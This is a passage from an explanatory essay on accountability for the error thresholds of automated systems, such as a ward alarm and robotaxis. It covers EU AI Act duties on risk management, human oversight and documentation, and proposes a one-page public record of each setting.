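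The ward has the same problem. Setting A leads to about 40 misses in 10,000 assessments, whichever nurse is on duty. If one of those patients dies after a nurse trusted a low score, the inquiry should ask who accepted the 40 misses as well as why the nurse didn't notice the error. The nurse should answer for the death only if they had the information, time and authority to prevent it. If the hospital's tests show that nurses catch only 40% of scores that are too low, its managers know that relying on nurses to catch these errors usually fails.

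The developer should be responsible for the software's accuracy and for describing that accuracy honestly. The hospital should be responsible for the threshold and for having enough staff to act on the alarms. Neither should be able to shift its responsibility to the nurse by stating in the manual that the user remains responsible.

### People who never agreed to the risk

Eight of the experts in Milford's interviews said the car shouldn't swerve onto the pavement, however the interviewers changed the scenario, because its occupant had chosen to travel and the pedestrian hadn't agreed to the risk. Most patients haven't agreed to an alarm threshold either, since few of them know that one exists.

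A company can't ask every pedestrian for consent, but it can give the people affected by its system's errors a say through representatives, such as patients and nurses on the committee that sets the alarm threshold, or disability groups when a city discusses how robotaxis approach crosswalks. When most of the harm falls on outsiders, a regulator should also cap that harm, because a company has an incentive to put its customers first.

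The questions should be specific. A hospital could ask patients how many unnecessary bedside visits, some of them at night, they would accept for one more deterioration caught in time. That is more useful than asking whether a car should spare a child or a pensioner. But the answers shouldn't decide the setting alone, because surveys show what people think, which Roff distinguishes from what is right. A majority might accept a setting that puts most of the risk on wheelchair users.

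People can object to a setting only if they know about it. Companies often call these settings trade secrets, but security is a better reason to keep some of them confidential. Someone planning an attack who knew exactly what makes a chatbot company call the police could stay just short of it. Publishing how many reports turned out to be mistaken carries no such risk. A threshold on its own may also mean little to outsiders, because some products' scores aren't probabilities. Companies should therefore publish their error rates and who bears the errors, and give the exact rules to a regulator.

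### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act will make many developers write down judgements of this kind, but leaves most of the judging to them. Under the European Commission's *Article 9*, the developer of a high-risk system must look for foreseeable risks throughout the system's life and reduce them through design as far as technically feasible. The remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable", but the article specifies neither an acceptable rate nor who decides. The developer must also consider whether the system is likely to harm children or other vulnerable groups.

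Article 9 requires testing against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", so a developer can't see the results and then choose a pass mark that the system meets.

Article 14, on human oversight, in the European Commission's text, requires the developer to provide an override and a way to stop the system, and to help the people overseeing it understand its limits and remain aware of automation bias. For systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for police and border control. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, criticises the focus on developers for not adequately addressing design and context as causes of the bias. The criticism seems right, because knowing about automation bias won't much help a nurse who has only 25 seconds for each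 chart.

Article 15 in the European Commission's text requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy. It also requires developers of systems that keep learning after release to prevent feedback loops, in which biased outputs affect what the system learns next. The ward software could develop such a loop if it learned from records in which successful alarms looked like false ones.

The European Commission's *Annex IV* comes closest to requiring an account of the ethical choices. Developers must document the main design choices and the reasons for them, what the system optimises for, the trade-offs made in meeting the AI Act's requirements, and how accurate the system is for particular groups. The people responsible must sign and date the test reports. The file is for regulators and the bodies that certify products, so the people the system affects, such as patients and pedestrians, may never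 see it.

None of these duties applies yet. In the 2026 amendment, the European Parliament and the Council of the European Union explain that technical standards and national enforcement arrangements were late, which made compliance harder than expected. They therefore postponed the duties:

| Type of system | When Articles 9, 14 and 15 apply |
|---|---|
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as sorting emergency calls | 2 December 2027 |
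| AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| AI in cars, aircraft and machinery | Not directly, because separate product laws cover them |
| High-risk systems already in use on the relevant date | Only if their design changes significantly afterwards |
| High-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest, even without such a change |

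The exceptions matter for safety-critical systems. Driverless taxis fall outside the three articles, so in the EU their settings depend on vehicle law such as Regulation 2022/1426. The ward software would be covered as a medical device from August 2028 if it needs outside certification. But a private hospital that installed it in 2027 could keep using it without these protections as long as its design stayed much the same. Under the Future of Life Institute's text, the Commission can also relax some requirements for products whose own safety laws give equal or better protection, and it has until August 2027 to say which.

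### The record of a setting

A hospital doesn't have to wait for the law. It can put the main facts about a setting on one page that a nurse, a patient or an inspector could follow. For the ward alarm, with setting A, the page could look like this:

| | |
|---|---|
| Setting | Alarm threshold for adult wards |
| Value | 5% chance of death or intensive care within 24 hours |
| Judgement behind it | One miss is as bad as 19 false alarms |
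| Errors accepted | 40 misses and 980 false alarms in 10,000 assessments |
| Who bears them | Patients bear the misses, 30 of the 40 among older patients. Nurses bear most of the false alarms, along with patients who wait while a nurse answers one |
| Alternative rejected | Setting B, with 80 misses and 294 false alarms |
| Evidence | Last year's patients at this hospital, with a calibration check near 5% |
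| People consulted | Ward nurses, doctors on call and patient representatives |
| Approved by | The medical director, with name, signature and date |
| Next review | In six months, or earlier if the software changes or nurses answer fewer than 68% of alarms |

The judgement has its own row so people can challenge it separately from the evidence. A patient representative who thinks a miss is as bad as 30 false alarms can ask the hospital to lower the threshold to about 3% without disputing the software's results.

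If nurses answered fewer than 68% of setting A's alarms, fewer patients would get help than under setting B with a 90% response rate.
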